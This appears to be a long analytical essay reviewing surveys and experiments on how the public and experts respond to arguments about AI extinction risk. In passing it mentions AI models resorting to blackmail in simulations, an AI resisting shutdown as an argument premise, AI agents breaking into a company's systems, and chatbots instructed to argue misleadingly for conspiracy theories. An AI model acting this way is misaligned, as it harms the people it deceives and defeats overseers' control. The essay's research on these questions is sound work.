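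The written comments are more informative because some experts attacked the reasoning, which the Nijmegen students hadn't done. One objected to extrapolating from data points, noting that if Moore's law continued forever, we would eventually build transistors smaller than the Planck length. Another complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". An argument that the public doesn't challenge may therefore fail with the experts whom journalists and lawmakers later consult.

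Experts can still lack the relevant background. Of those surveyed, 63% had either never heard of *instrumental convergence* or only heard of it. This is the idea behind premise 4, that very different goals lead to the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. People who knew more about AI safety tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with *scalable oversight*, the supervision of systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

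Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. Scepticism could also cause unfamiliarity, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Safety researchers, who know these terms from their work, made up about 9% of the sample and may account for part of the pattern.

### Why people rejected the extinction statement

Very few people give reasons that address the premises of AI-risk arguments. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a survey soon afterwards, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* then asked a new sample of 1,101 people whether they agreed and why, and sorted the replies of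 the 342 who disagreed into categories, with some replies in more than one.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of it | 5% |
| It's science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common complaint was about the comparison. "It's not nuclear war bad," wrote one respondent. Others said that climate change was more urgent, and people below the median age were more likely to mention other priorities (43.3%) than older people (27.8%). Some of these people may have accepted that AI is dangerous but objected to ranking it beside two of the worst threats, as the statement did.

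Others denied the conclusion. Only the replies about control and capability clearly address the six premises, and many of those rest on the belief that an AI can do only what someone has programmed it to do. But the statement is just a conclusion with a list of famous signatures, so people had no argument to assess and had to supply their own reasoning.

Several replies are less convincing now than when they were given. One person wasn't worried because Siri couldn't reliably take down a text message, but AI agents have since broken into a company's systems. Another recalled writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and observed that 39 years later everyone was still here, which is an example of the false-alarm effect.

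Rethink Priorities warns that people may not know their real reasons for disagreeing and may make up a sensible one when asked. If so, answering that reason wouldn't change their minds. The sample also wasn't representative of the country, so the percentages are rough.

### When misleading arguments persuade just as well

None of these studies of AI risk made a properly controlled comparison between a sound argument and a misleading one. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison for conspiracy theories. In four experiments, 3,996 US adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as that the government was involved in the 9/11 attacks. They then discussed it with an AI chatbot secretly instructed to argue for or against the theory.

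In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o without its safety training. Its arguments for a conspiracy theory raised participants' belief in it by 13.7 points out of 100, and its arguments against one lowered belief by 12.1 points. The sizes of these effects didn't differ reliably. Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as slightly stronger (4.11 out of 5) than the arguments against them (3.84). The ordinary version of GPT-4o gave similar results.

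Among later models, Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat better at promoting the theories, Gemini 3 Pro was somewhat better at debunking them, and Grok 4 did about equally well at both. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction to mislead and argued against the theories instead. The experiments therefore found that debunking the theories did not generally change people's beliefs more than promoting them did, except when the model refused to argue for a falsehood.

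False claims were only part of the reason. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, it sometimes argued against the theory instead, but when it argued for the theory, its arguments still had about 64% of their usual effect. It chose suggestive facts and left out the context, so someone who checked every sentence might have found nothing wrong. An advocate can do the same with AI risk, even by accident, by describing a real break-in accurately but leaving the audience to guess at the context.

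The truth did have some advantages. Debunking was twice as likely as promotion to shift someone by 40 points or more (16% against 8% in the first experiment). In the fourth experiment, people were much more willing to post against a theory after hearing it debunked than to post in favour of one after hearing it promoted. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe, so a sloppy argument for AI risk might persuade people without leading many of them to repeat it.

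Conspiracy theories are an imperfect stand-in for AI risk, because informed people disagree about AI risk. A chatbot that answers a person's own questions is also much more persuasive than a paragraph in a poll. But these experiments had far more participants than the ones in Nijmegen, and both show that people can fail to penalise bad reasoning.

Participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory were then told that the chatbot had misled them, and had a second conversation that corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 17.7 points, to below its original level. Costello and colleagues find this encouraging, and it is for efforts to correct conspiracy beliefs. But it also suggests that if advocates persuade a listener with a misleading argument and she later learns that it was misleading, she could end up more sceptical than if she had never heard it. The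 experiments didn't test whether a sound argument for the same conclusion would then win her back.

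## What a single strong warning does, and whether familiarity blunts it

Most people who hear a warning about AI see a few headlines or go to one talk, and never get a correction or a second conversation. Several studies have measured how a single exposure like this affects people's views. Most of the warnings were severe, but some contained hardly any argument.

### Headlines and the distraction hypothesis

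The largest of these studies tested the common complaint that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, call this the *distraction hypothesis*. Some critics add that the distraction suits technology companies.

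The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. They registered their hypotheses in advance. One group read five headlines, each with its opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the three sets would differ in content but not in tone or political slant.

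Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how big their impact would be. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines compared with seeing no headlines. The last column is the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the many hypotheses tested.

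| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
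| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines slightly raised belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, and the effect depended partly on how the researchers asked. On a five-point scale, belief rose by about a quarter of a point, or 6% to 7% of the scale's range. On the ten-point scale, it rose by only 3% of the range, which could be due to chance.

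Six of the seven ratings of immediate harms rose after extinction warnings, though only one rose reliably. If the warnings had distracted people from these harms, the ratings should have fallen. The seventh fell by 0.42 in the second experiment, narrowly missing the usual threshold for significance. A few weeks later, the third experiment, with 4,800 people, found no such drop.

People in the third experiment thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, but they rated the impact of the two as about equal. This is odd, since existential harms include catastrophe for the whole species. The scale may not have gone high enough to show a difference, or people may have taken the question to be about importance in general.

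The first few rows show a slight rise in belief in the danger, and for advocates the direction matters more than the size. If a severe claim with almost no argument made most people immediately reject the idea, belief would have fallen. However, a small average rise could hide a minority who thought the headlines were ridiculous.

Distraction could still happen in institutions, where time and money are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, makes this point about the experiments and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. But President Biden's executive order on AI, issued days earlier, also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs.

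*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) concludes that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, because attention to current harms has held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction. This is reasonable evidence against a large effect. But interest in AI in general grew over the same period, and nobody knows how much attention current harms would have received without the talk of extinction.

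### Seven pages instead of five headlines

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it. Between January and May 2026, they recruited US residents with no computing background and gave each a much longer text, a packet of seven or eight pages. They kept the 815 people who answered at least seven of nine comprehension questions correctly.

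Four of the packets were neutral explainers about language models or recommendation systems, written in two versions. One stated that nobody fully understood how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody understood "the mechanisms behind them".

The fifth packet, which the researchers called Doomsday, went to 97 of the 815. It contained extracts from the Center for AI Safety's overview of catastrophic risks, a New York Times article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about AI, and a report by the AI company Anthropic on simulations in which AI models resorted to blackmail. This packet is much closer to a full case for AI risk than a headline is.

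On five-point scales, Doomsday readers' view of AI's effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85, and their confidence in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence for these changes with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if views of AI's effect on society had changed than if they hadn't. For confidence in safety testing, they were 37 times more likely. Opinions about whether AI would replace human workers hardly changed.

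The study measured fear of losing control of AI, the outcome closest to existential risk, with different statements before and after reading, so the drop from 3.21 to 3.07 may not mean that readers became less afraid. Beforehand, people said whether they agreed that AI could influence opinions, for example. Afterwards, they said whether humans might become unable to turn advanced AI off, which is harder to accept. Readers of the neutral packets answered the same questions, so they are a useful comparison.

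| Change after reading | Doomsday packet | Average of the four neutral packets |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society (higher is better) | −0.40 | +0.10 |
| Confidence in safety testing | −0.32 | +0.18 |
| Agreement that humans may lose control | −0.14 | −0.55 |

Doomsday readers ended up about half a point more pessimistic than neutral readers about society and safety testing, and about 0.4 points more inclined to think that humans may lose control. The last gap is less certain because it shrinks to about 0.2 if the comparison includes only the two packets on language models.

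Human-sounding wording made almost no difference. With the data for both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. Advocates probably don't need to worry much about writing that a model "thinks". However, the Doomsday packet differed from the others in subject, sources and severity, so the experiment can't show whether people changed their minds because of the arguments, Hinton's reputation or the blackmail story.

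### Older results, and a test of fear

In an early study published in 2023, Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, an advocacy group, gave each of 500 American and Dutch participants one of ten articles or videos about AI and extinction. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised it 4.8 points more than articles did.

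She also asked people to name the most likely causes of human extinction. Afterwards, 40% either ranked AI higher or named it for the first time.

In April 2023 the group repeated the study with 350 Americans and seven news items, and Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* describes the results. Average estimates rose by 11 points after Eliezer Yudkowsky's TIME article, which called for AI development to be shut down, but by only about 4 points after another TIME article and one from Fox News. The article with a very severe claim and a very large demand therefore raised estimates at least as much as any other item, but the ranking is uncertain because only 50 people read each one.

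Neither study had a control group, so both share the weaknesses of Wilson's pilot. Participants in both were also much less familiar with AI risk than most Americans are now. Before reading anything, only 6.9% of people in the first round, collected in December 2022, named AI as a possible cause of extinction, compared with 12.3% in the second.

The average rise of 6.8 points in the first study is about five times the 1.3 points in the AI Impacts polls, perhaps partly because the arguments in those polls were very short. In the Observatory's studies, longer articles tended to make more people aware of the risk.

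In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna describes a later master's project at Oxford that did include a control group. The study randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a frightening article, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two or a control condition. All three articles explained that powerful AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control.

The frightening article raised perceived risk the most, but readers found it less credible. Of its readers, 9% gave existential risk the highest of seven ratings, compared with 2% of the control group. Support for a federal AI regulator was higher among readers of all three articles than in the control group, with no reliable difference between the articles. Because each tone was represented by only one article, something other than fear may have caused the differences. Johanna warns that the project tested too many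 things without firm hypotheses.

The loss of credibility is a possible harm that the other studies would miss. A reader can raise her estimate of the danger and still think the article was overdone. If she then trusts its author less, the effect will appear only when she hears the next argument, after the experiment has ended.

In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the US, the UK and Australia each read one story about harm from AI. Every story raised concern, but stories about an identifiable victim raised it more than stories about statistics.

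### A talk at Harvard

All these studies measured averages. To find out whether earlier exposure makes people harder to persuade, researchers also need to know what each person had already heard. Kestin and Soares (2026) come closest to this in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. His talk lasted about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising common objections, including that language models may understand human values because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

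Before and after the event, attendees used their phones to complete an anonymous survey. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded, choosing one of seven ranges from "under 5%" to "above 95%". About 180 people came, and Kestin and Soares could match both surveys for 89 of them.

Average p(doom), calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 chose the same range again. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

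The second survey also asked how much people had heard about these arguments before that day.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The one other person had heard nothing at all. Familiarity and change were correlated at −0.38, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The last row is much weaker evidence than the rest because it covers only ten people. Their average fall of 4 points is 40 points in total, which two people could produce by each moving down one of the wider ranges.

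### Why familiar people moved less

In the table, the people who had heard the most about AI risk were the hardest to move. This could support advocates' worry about inoculation, but if earlier arguments had put these people off the idea, they should have started with lower estimates than the newcomers. Kestin and Soares found no significant relationship between familiarity and starting estimates. A sample of 89 would often miss a correlation weaker than about 0.3, so a modest difference is still possible.

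A simpler explanation is that familiar people had heard most of it already. Suppose a person's estimate is the average of every case they have heard, and Soares's talk points to 90%. Someone at 50% who has heard *n* earlier cases then moves by

(90 − 50) ÷ (n + 1)

With two earlier cases the rise is 13 points, and with twelve it is 3. These numbers are chosen to resemble the results, but they show that the rise can shrink without any resistance, because each new case counts for less when someone has already heard many.

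The starting estimates are a problem for this explanation too. If earlier talks had moved familiar people as much as this one moved newcomers, familiar people should have arrived with higher estimates than newcomers, but both groups started near 50%. Selection probably explains this. A newcomer who spends an evening at a talk with that title is probably worried already, so the two groups may have started with similar estimates for different reasons.

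The people who matter most to the dispute over weak arguments, those who heard a silly version of the case for AI risk in 2023 and decided it was nonsense, also probably stayed away from the talk. Forty people who answered the first survey have no matching second one. Some may have left early because they disliked the talk, or they may just have put their phones away.

Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to judge the objections raised in the conversation, such as the one about language models. That could explain why two of them lowered their estimates, but it fits less well with the larger group who knew a great deal, where only one person lowered theirs. In Field's survey of AI experts, people who knew more about safety research tended to be more worried, so knowledge doesn't generally seem to lower estimates.

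Social pressure may account for part of the rise. People answered the same question twice within about an hour, the second time after hearing a speaker who plainly wanted a higher number. Newcomers had less reason to stick to their first answer, which may have been little more than a guess. Anonymity would have reduced the pressure. Newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, though they could have pleased the speaker without reporting more confidence.

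A less obvious problem is that people answered the familiarity question only after the event, so the talk could have affected their answers. Someone who had just learned a lot might realise how little they had known and choose "a little", while someone who was unimpressed might say they had heard it all before. Either response would produce some of the gradient even if earlier exposure had no effect. Asking the question in the first survey would have avoided this.

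The same pattern appears with topics that have no history of exaggerated warnings. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had people write a story with an AI system about how a policy problem might affect their own lives. In a 1,007-person experiment on cuts to science funding, this raised support for funding by 0.32 standard deviations, compared with reading an expert's story, among people who knew little about the subject. The effect was close to zero among people who knew more.

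A second experiment, on cyberattacks against satellites, also found larger effects among people less familiar with the topic, though the difference was reliable only in comparisons with people who had written about something unrelated. Hardly anyone has heard a bad argument about satellite security, so familiarity alone can apparently make people harder to influence. The Harvard result is therefore poor evidence that earlier arguments about AI made people less receptive.

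The survey also didn't measure the quality of what people had heard. "A great deal" could mean ten research papers or two years of alarming video clips, and the dispute is about whether that difference matters. Even if Kestin and Soares had asked, they would have had too few people to compare, because with only 16 people in each half of that group, they could reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation or more.

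Both of them also appeared on stage, and Soares has spent years trying to convince people of the conclusion. This probably did not affect the arithmetic, and they published the awkward result about experts, but it is another reason to repeat the survey at an event run by someone with no stake in the answer.

### Whether the change lasts

None of these studies shows how long the effects last. The second survey at Harvard came right after the event, and the Doomsday readers answered in the same session. Hoes and Gilardi report no later follow-up, and they excluded people who had taken part in one experiment from the others. Georgiadis didn't investigate duration either, but cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted.

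The only follow-up after several months comes from interviews with AI researchers. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates spoke to 97 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each and presented arguments close to premises 3 and 4, about unintended goals and resisting shutdown. *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023) reports that five or six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said they had taken some new action at work because of it.

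Those are high numbers for one conversation, and 82 of the 86 people Gates contacted replied, so selective replies can't explain much of the result. But the question about beliefs allowed only yes or no, so a researcher who had become more sceptical could also truthfully say yes. There was no comparison group. Some people may have been polite to an interviewer they liked, but politeness doesn't explain all of the answers. People who said during the interview that they had changed their minds about something were more likely to report a lasting effect later (a correlation of 0.49).

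In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates also found that researchers who had already heard of AI safety were slightly more sympathetic to the arguments. Inoculation would have made them less sympathetic, but, as in Field's survey, they may have been sympathetic before they heard of AI safety. Newcomers may have been more likely to report a lasting effect, but Gates says it is hard to tell.

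For a proper test, researchers would compare randomised groups and ask people about AI again weeks later. If a warning raises p(doom) by 3 points and half of that lasts, the remaining difference is 1.5 points, which would take the 4,444 people per group calculated earlier to detect.

Over a month in late 2026, the comparison group would also hear plenty of other warnings about AI in the news, so the gap between the groups could shrink even if nobody forgot anything. Researchers could ask both groups what else they had come across during the month. If they also gave everybody the same second argument at the follow-up, the study would become an order experiment.

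## Whether extinction or nearer harms move people more

Most of the warnings in those studies were about extinction or other catastrophes, so they can't show whether a message about jobs, children or electricity bills would have moved people more. A few recent studies compare such harms directly. Extinction came last in two of them, and superintelligence came 13th out of 16 in a third. But none of these studies seems to have made sure the messages were equally well argued, so the severity of the harms may not be the reason for the low rankings.

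### The Social Change Lab trial

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran a preregistered randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI and reported how willing they were to act. On an index of mobilisation, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by a technology founder, relies heavily on these results.

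A score of 14 sounds like near-total failure, but what it means depends on how the index works, and the essay gives only the scores. The top harm scores exactly 100, so the scale is presumably relative. There are two common ways to build one:

- **Proportion of the top harm:** score = 100 × effect of this harm ÷ effect of the top harm. If reading about environmental harm made an extra 10% of people willing to act, reading about extinction made an extra 1.4% willing.
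- **Stretching the range:** score = 100 × (this harm − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest). If 28% of people acted after reading about the top harm and 24% after reading about the bottom one, a score of 14 means 24.6%.

Extinction is almost useless as a message if the scores are proportions, but it could be nearly as good as the best message if the scores were stretched to fill the whole scale. Stretching would normally give the weakest harm a score of 0, but extinction could still get 14 if the index averages several measures and extinction didn't come last on all of them.

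More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. This figure covers everyone in the trial, so it doesn't show which harms prompted them to sign.

The differences between harms are also less certain than the size of the sample suggests. Social Change Lab planned to compare eight groups, according to its funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors choose projects to support. If the trial kept that plan, each group had about 433 people. If a quarter of them signed, the smallest detectable difference by the rule of thumb used earlier is √(16 × 0.1875 ÷ 433), or about 8 percentage points. A rating of willingness may detect smaller effects than a signature does, but the gap between jobs and relationships could easily be noise.

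Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act on harms happening now and on harms to others, especially people they feel responsible for. Researchers can't randomly assign anger, so angry people may have already been prepared to act. The ranking probably also shifts with the news. In the week when the scandal over sexualised images made by the chatbot Grok peaked, anger about child safety surged in participants' written answers.

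The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) describes research by Social Change Lab, possibly the same trial, in which AI-enabled warfare caused the most concern. The newsletter concludes from this that warfare is the harm most likely to prompt protest. If it is the same trial, that conclusion doesn't follow, because environmental harm ranked first for action.

An online experiment described by the economist Abel Brodeur provides a little independent evidence for the environmental result. Negative messages about AI and the environment increased support for regulation and reduced support for subsidies. It made hardly any difference whether the messenger was a scientist or a journalist.

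### Choosing between 18 messages

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and respondents picked the most and the least compelling. Everyone answered 15 questions, so each message appeared about 3,500 times.

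Pollsters call this *maximum difference scaling*. In its simplest form, the score is

(times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

A message that people pick equally often as best and worst scores zero.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People tended to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk did worst overall. It ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

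Weapons of mass destruction are also a severe threat, so severity alone can't explain the ranking. People may find it easier to imagine someone using AI to make a weapon than to imagine an AI taking over. The argument about catastrophic tools also did well in the AI Impacts polls.

With only three messages per theme, one unpersuasive message can bring down a theme's average. One of the mental health messages was "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average rises to zero. The existential risk messages could include a similarly unpersuasive one, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme mattered more than style. They kept the messages similar in length but don't report matching them on the strength of their reasoning.

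The method also can't show that a message fails, because someone who would be persuaded by all four messages on the screen still has to call one of them the least compelling. And campaigners rarely show the public an extinction message next to one about jobs.

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but they didn't ask anyone to do either. In their focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The jobs theme may therefore produce less action than its winning score suggests, which would fit its middling 58 in the British trial.

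Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, and a third works for the campaign agency Blue State. The fourth is at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They know a lot about campaigning, but they had a strategy to recommend and present the poll as confirming it.

### Why extinction messages might do badly

Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological barriers. They call this part of their case inferential because they have no experiments showing that any of the barriers operates when people hear about AI.

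One explanation is that people avoid thinking about death. According to *terror management theory*, a reminder of mortality makes people cling to what they already believe and dismiss the message. But the stories the paper uses as its best example of engaging the public are about teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Those stories also remind people of death, yet Google searches for "AI regulation" rose from almost nothing when they were in the news.

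Another proposed barrier is *exponential growth bias*, the tendency to underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling, which makes a scenario in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves feel unrealistic. This could explain why people don't believe a warning, but not why people who do believe it do nothing. Most Americans in the Politico poll took the danger seriously, so disbelief is probably no longer the main obstacle in the United States.

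The remaining barrier is that an AI takeover resembles nothing people have lived through. People remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, which psychologists call the *self-reference effect*. Trippenbach and colleagues consider an apparent counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected public opinion. They reply that millions of people still remembered bombed cities, and that every schoolchild had seen pictures of Hiroshima.

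That seems a reasonable answer, but it weakens the point about death. If people will respond to a film about the destruction of their whole society as long as they can picture it, then being unable to picture it matters more than the deaths. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in 2026, about nine months after the message test, may have helped people picture it.

### What people say worries them

Also in October 2025, the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans how concerned they were about 16 possible harms from AI. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control worried people most, according to Travis M.'s *Study Report*. Every harm except the suffering of AI systems averaged above 2 ("somewhat concerned") on a scale from 0 to 4. Many harms scored too close together to rank reliably.

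The table compares the three studies. A dash means that there is no comparable figure.

| Harm | Social Change Lab index | Trippenbach and colleagues, rank out of 6 | Travis M., rank out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 | – | – |
| Job losses | 58 | 1 | 4 |
| Children | – | 2 | – |
| Weapons | – | 3 (mass destruction) | 6 (autonomous drones) |
| Relationships | 38 | – | 15 |
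| Extinction or superintelligence | 14 | 6 | 13 |

The two American studies left out environmental damage, the winner in Britain, so nobody knows whether it would have beaten jobs there.

How close a harm is to daily life doesn't predict these rankings very well. AI-generated junk articles and videos are among the closest harms, but they came 14th. Autonomous weapons, which few Americans have ever seen, came sixth. Concern about bonds with AI companions ranked low in the Clearer Thinking survey. But in an earlier five-country survey by the Seismic Foundation, slightly more people were concerned about AI's effect on relationships in general than about its effect on jobs (60% against 57%).

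The wording may also have made people worry less about superintelligence, since it was the only harm whose short definition included the word "hypothetical".

About half the participants also read a longer description of each harm, with examples. The one for superintelligence included a rough version of premise 4, that an AI told to make as much money as possible would try to stop anyone from switching it off. The longer descriptions raised average concern across all 16 harms by 0.14 points, which could be due to chance. That average doesn't show whether the superintelligence argument had an effect by itself.

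People who worried about one harm tended to worry about the others, with an average correlation of 0.48. Hoes and Gilardi also found that extinction headlines didn't reduce concern about immediate harms. A campaigner who talks about one of these harms therefore probably doesn't make the audience worry less about the rest.

The survey also gives some reason to doubt that people need a personal stake. While 55% of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, only 35% were highly concerned about its effects on their own lives. Just 2.4% worried more about themselves than about society. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* similarly reports that seven in ten people in the UK worried about AI's economic impact, but somewhat fewer worried about their own jobs. These results fit the British trial, in which concern for others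 moved people to act. Extinction would also harm others, but it may not bring anyone in particular to mind.

### Changing minds and getting signatures

People may worry about a harm, or find a message compelling, without acting on it. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both attitudes and actions in two preregistered experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Participants talked to an AI chatbot for about seven minutes on average. In most cases it tried to get them to sign a real petition, while a control group discussed a neutral subject such as recycling. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address.

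The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second.

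In the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for raising support for the petition but the worst for getting them to sign it. Facts added 16.2 points to signing, compared with 21.2 for helping people plan when and how they would act and 23.7 for letting the chatbot mix all the techniques.

These correlations don't prove that the two effects are unrelated. With eight strategies, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant, and with 15 versions about 0.5, so Hackenburg and colleagues could have missed a moderate one. They also compared strategies rather than individual people. The changes in attitude were concentrated among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, and the extra signatures among people who had.

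If AI risk works the same way, a ranking of what worries people is a poor guide to what they will sign, and trying to raise their p(doom) may be the wrong approach. Most Americans are already concerned, so a campaigner might get more signatures by giving them something specific to do than by arguing again that AI could cause extinction.

None of the petitions was about extinction from AI. One opposed facial recognition, and another, from the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, was about the risk of nuclear war. The first experiment's results were fairly consistent across its eight petitions, so a frightening subject doesn't seem to stop people from signing, at least when they are paid to take part in the conversation.

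Comparing turnout at a march with signatures on a petition shows little about which cause moves people more, because going to a march takes most of a day and signing a petition takes a few minutes. The Effective Altruism Forum essay makes this comparison. It contrasts a London protest in February 2026 held by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. About 300 people came to the protest, and the petition collected more than 1,800 signatures.

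Some evidence now supports the other side. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reports that after the OpenAI break-in, volunteer sign-ups at PauseAI doubled to about 100 per week. Sign-ups reached 681 in the week when an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. PauseAI also held protests in three cities that week, so the warning may not be the only cause of the increase.

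Several hundred volunteers are too small a share of the public for a poll of a thousand people to detect. A message that most people call the least compelling can still recruit a few who will give up their evenings for it, so average scores are more useful for winning votes than for finding organisers.

### Mobilising people for a different goal

If nearer harms do get more people to act, those people may want something quite different from what advocates worried about extinction want. One reader of the essay offered his own case in support of it. He thinks extinction risk is massively overblown and wouldn't join a movement devoted to it, but he would join one about the harms that are visible now. A broader movement could recruit people like him more easily, but he would probably leave when it turned to superintelligence.

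Campaigns against data centres show how this could happen. The Contentious Politics of AI Network lists some of their successes in early 2026. Anthropic and then most of the big technology companies pledged to cover the extra energy costs their data centres create, and the governor of Illinois announced a two-year suspension of tax breaks for new ones. That could satisfy a neighbour worried about her electricity bill, but a company that covers the extra costs can still train the same models. Refusing planning permission could slow AI development whatever the neighbours' motives, unless the company builds somewhere else.

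Social Change Lab wrote in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that activists had won bans on facial recognition in cities such as San Francisco, but that such campaigns were still scattered, dealt with specific harms, and hadn't joined into a movement about the larger risks of AI.

Supporters of a broad movement often point to climate change. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how climate campaigners made a global problem tangible by linking it to immediate harms such as traffic pollution. The comparison has a weakness, because cars cause both problems. A parent who gets petrol cars off her street to help her child's asthma also cuts carbon emissions. Keeping teenagers away from companion chatbots, however, does not help prevent a company from losing control of an AI system in its own laboratory.

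A little arithmetic shows how much of the support has to carry over. Let *t* be the share of people mobilised by a nearer harm who would also act to limit superintelligence. Starting with the nearer harm recruits more people for that goal if

t > people mobilised by the extinction message ÷ people mobilised by the nearer harm

This assumes that everyone who responds to the extinction message supports the limits. If the Social Change Lab scores are proportional to the number of people mobilised, *t* has to be above 14% for environmental harm, 24% for jobs and 37% for relationships, which all look achievable. But if the index exaggerates a small gap, as in the example of 28% against 24.6%, *t* would have to be above 88%, and the advantage would disappear if one reader in eight were like the commenter.

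Nobody seems to have measured *t*. The petition in the British trial was for AI regulation in general, so someone could sign it because of water use, deepfakes or extinction. Researchers could measure *t* by having people read about data centres and then offering them a petition to limit superintelligence.

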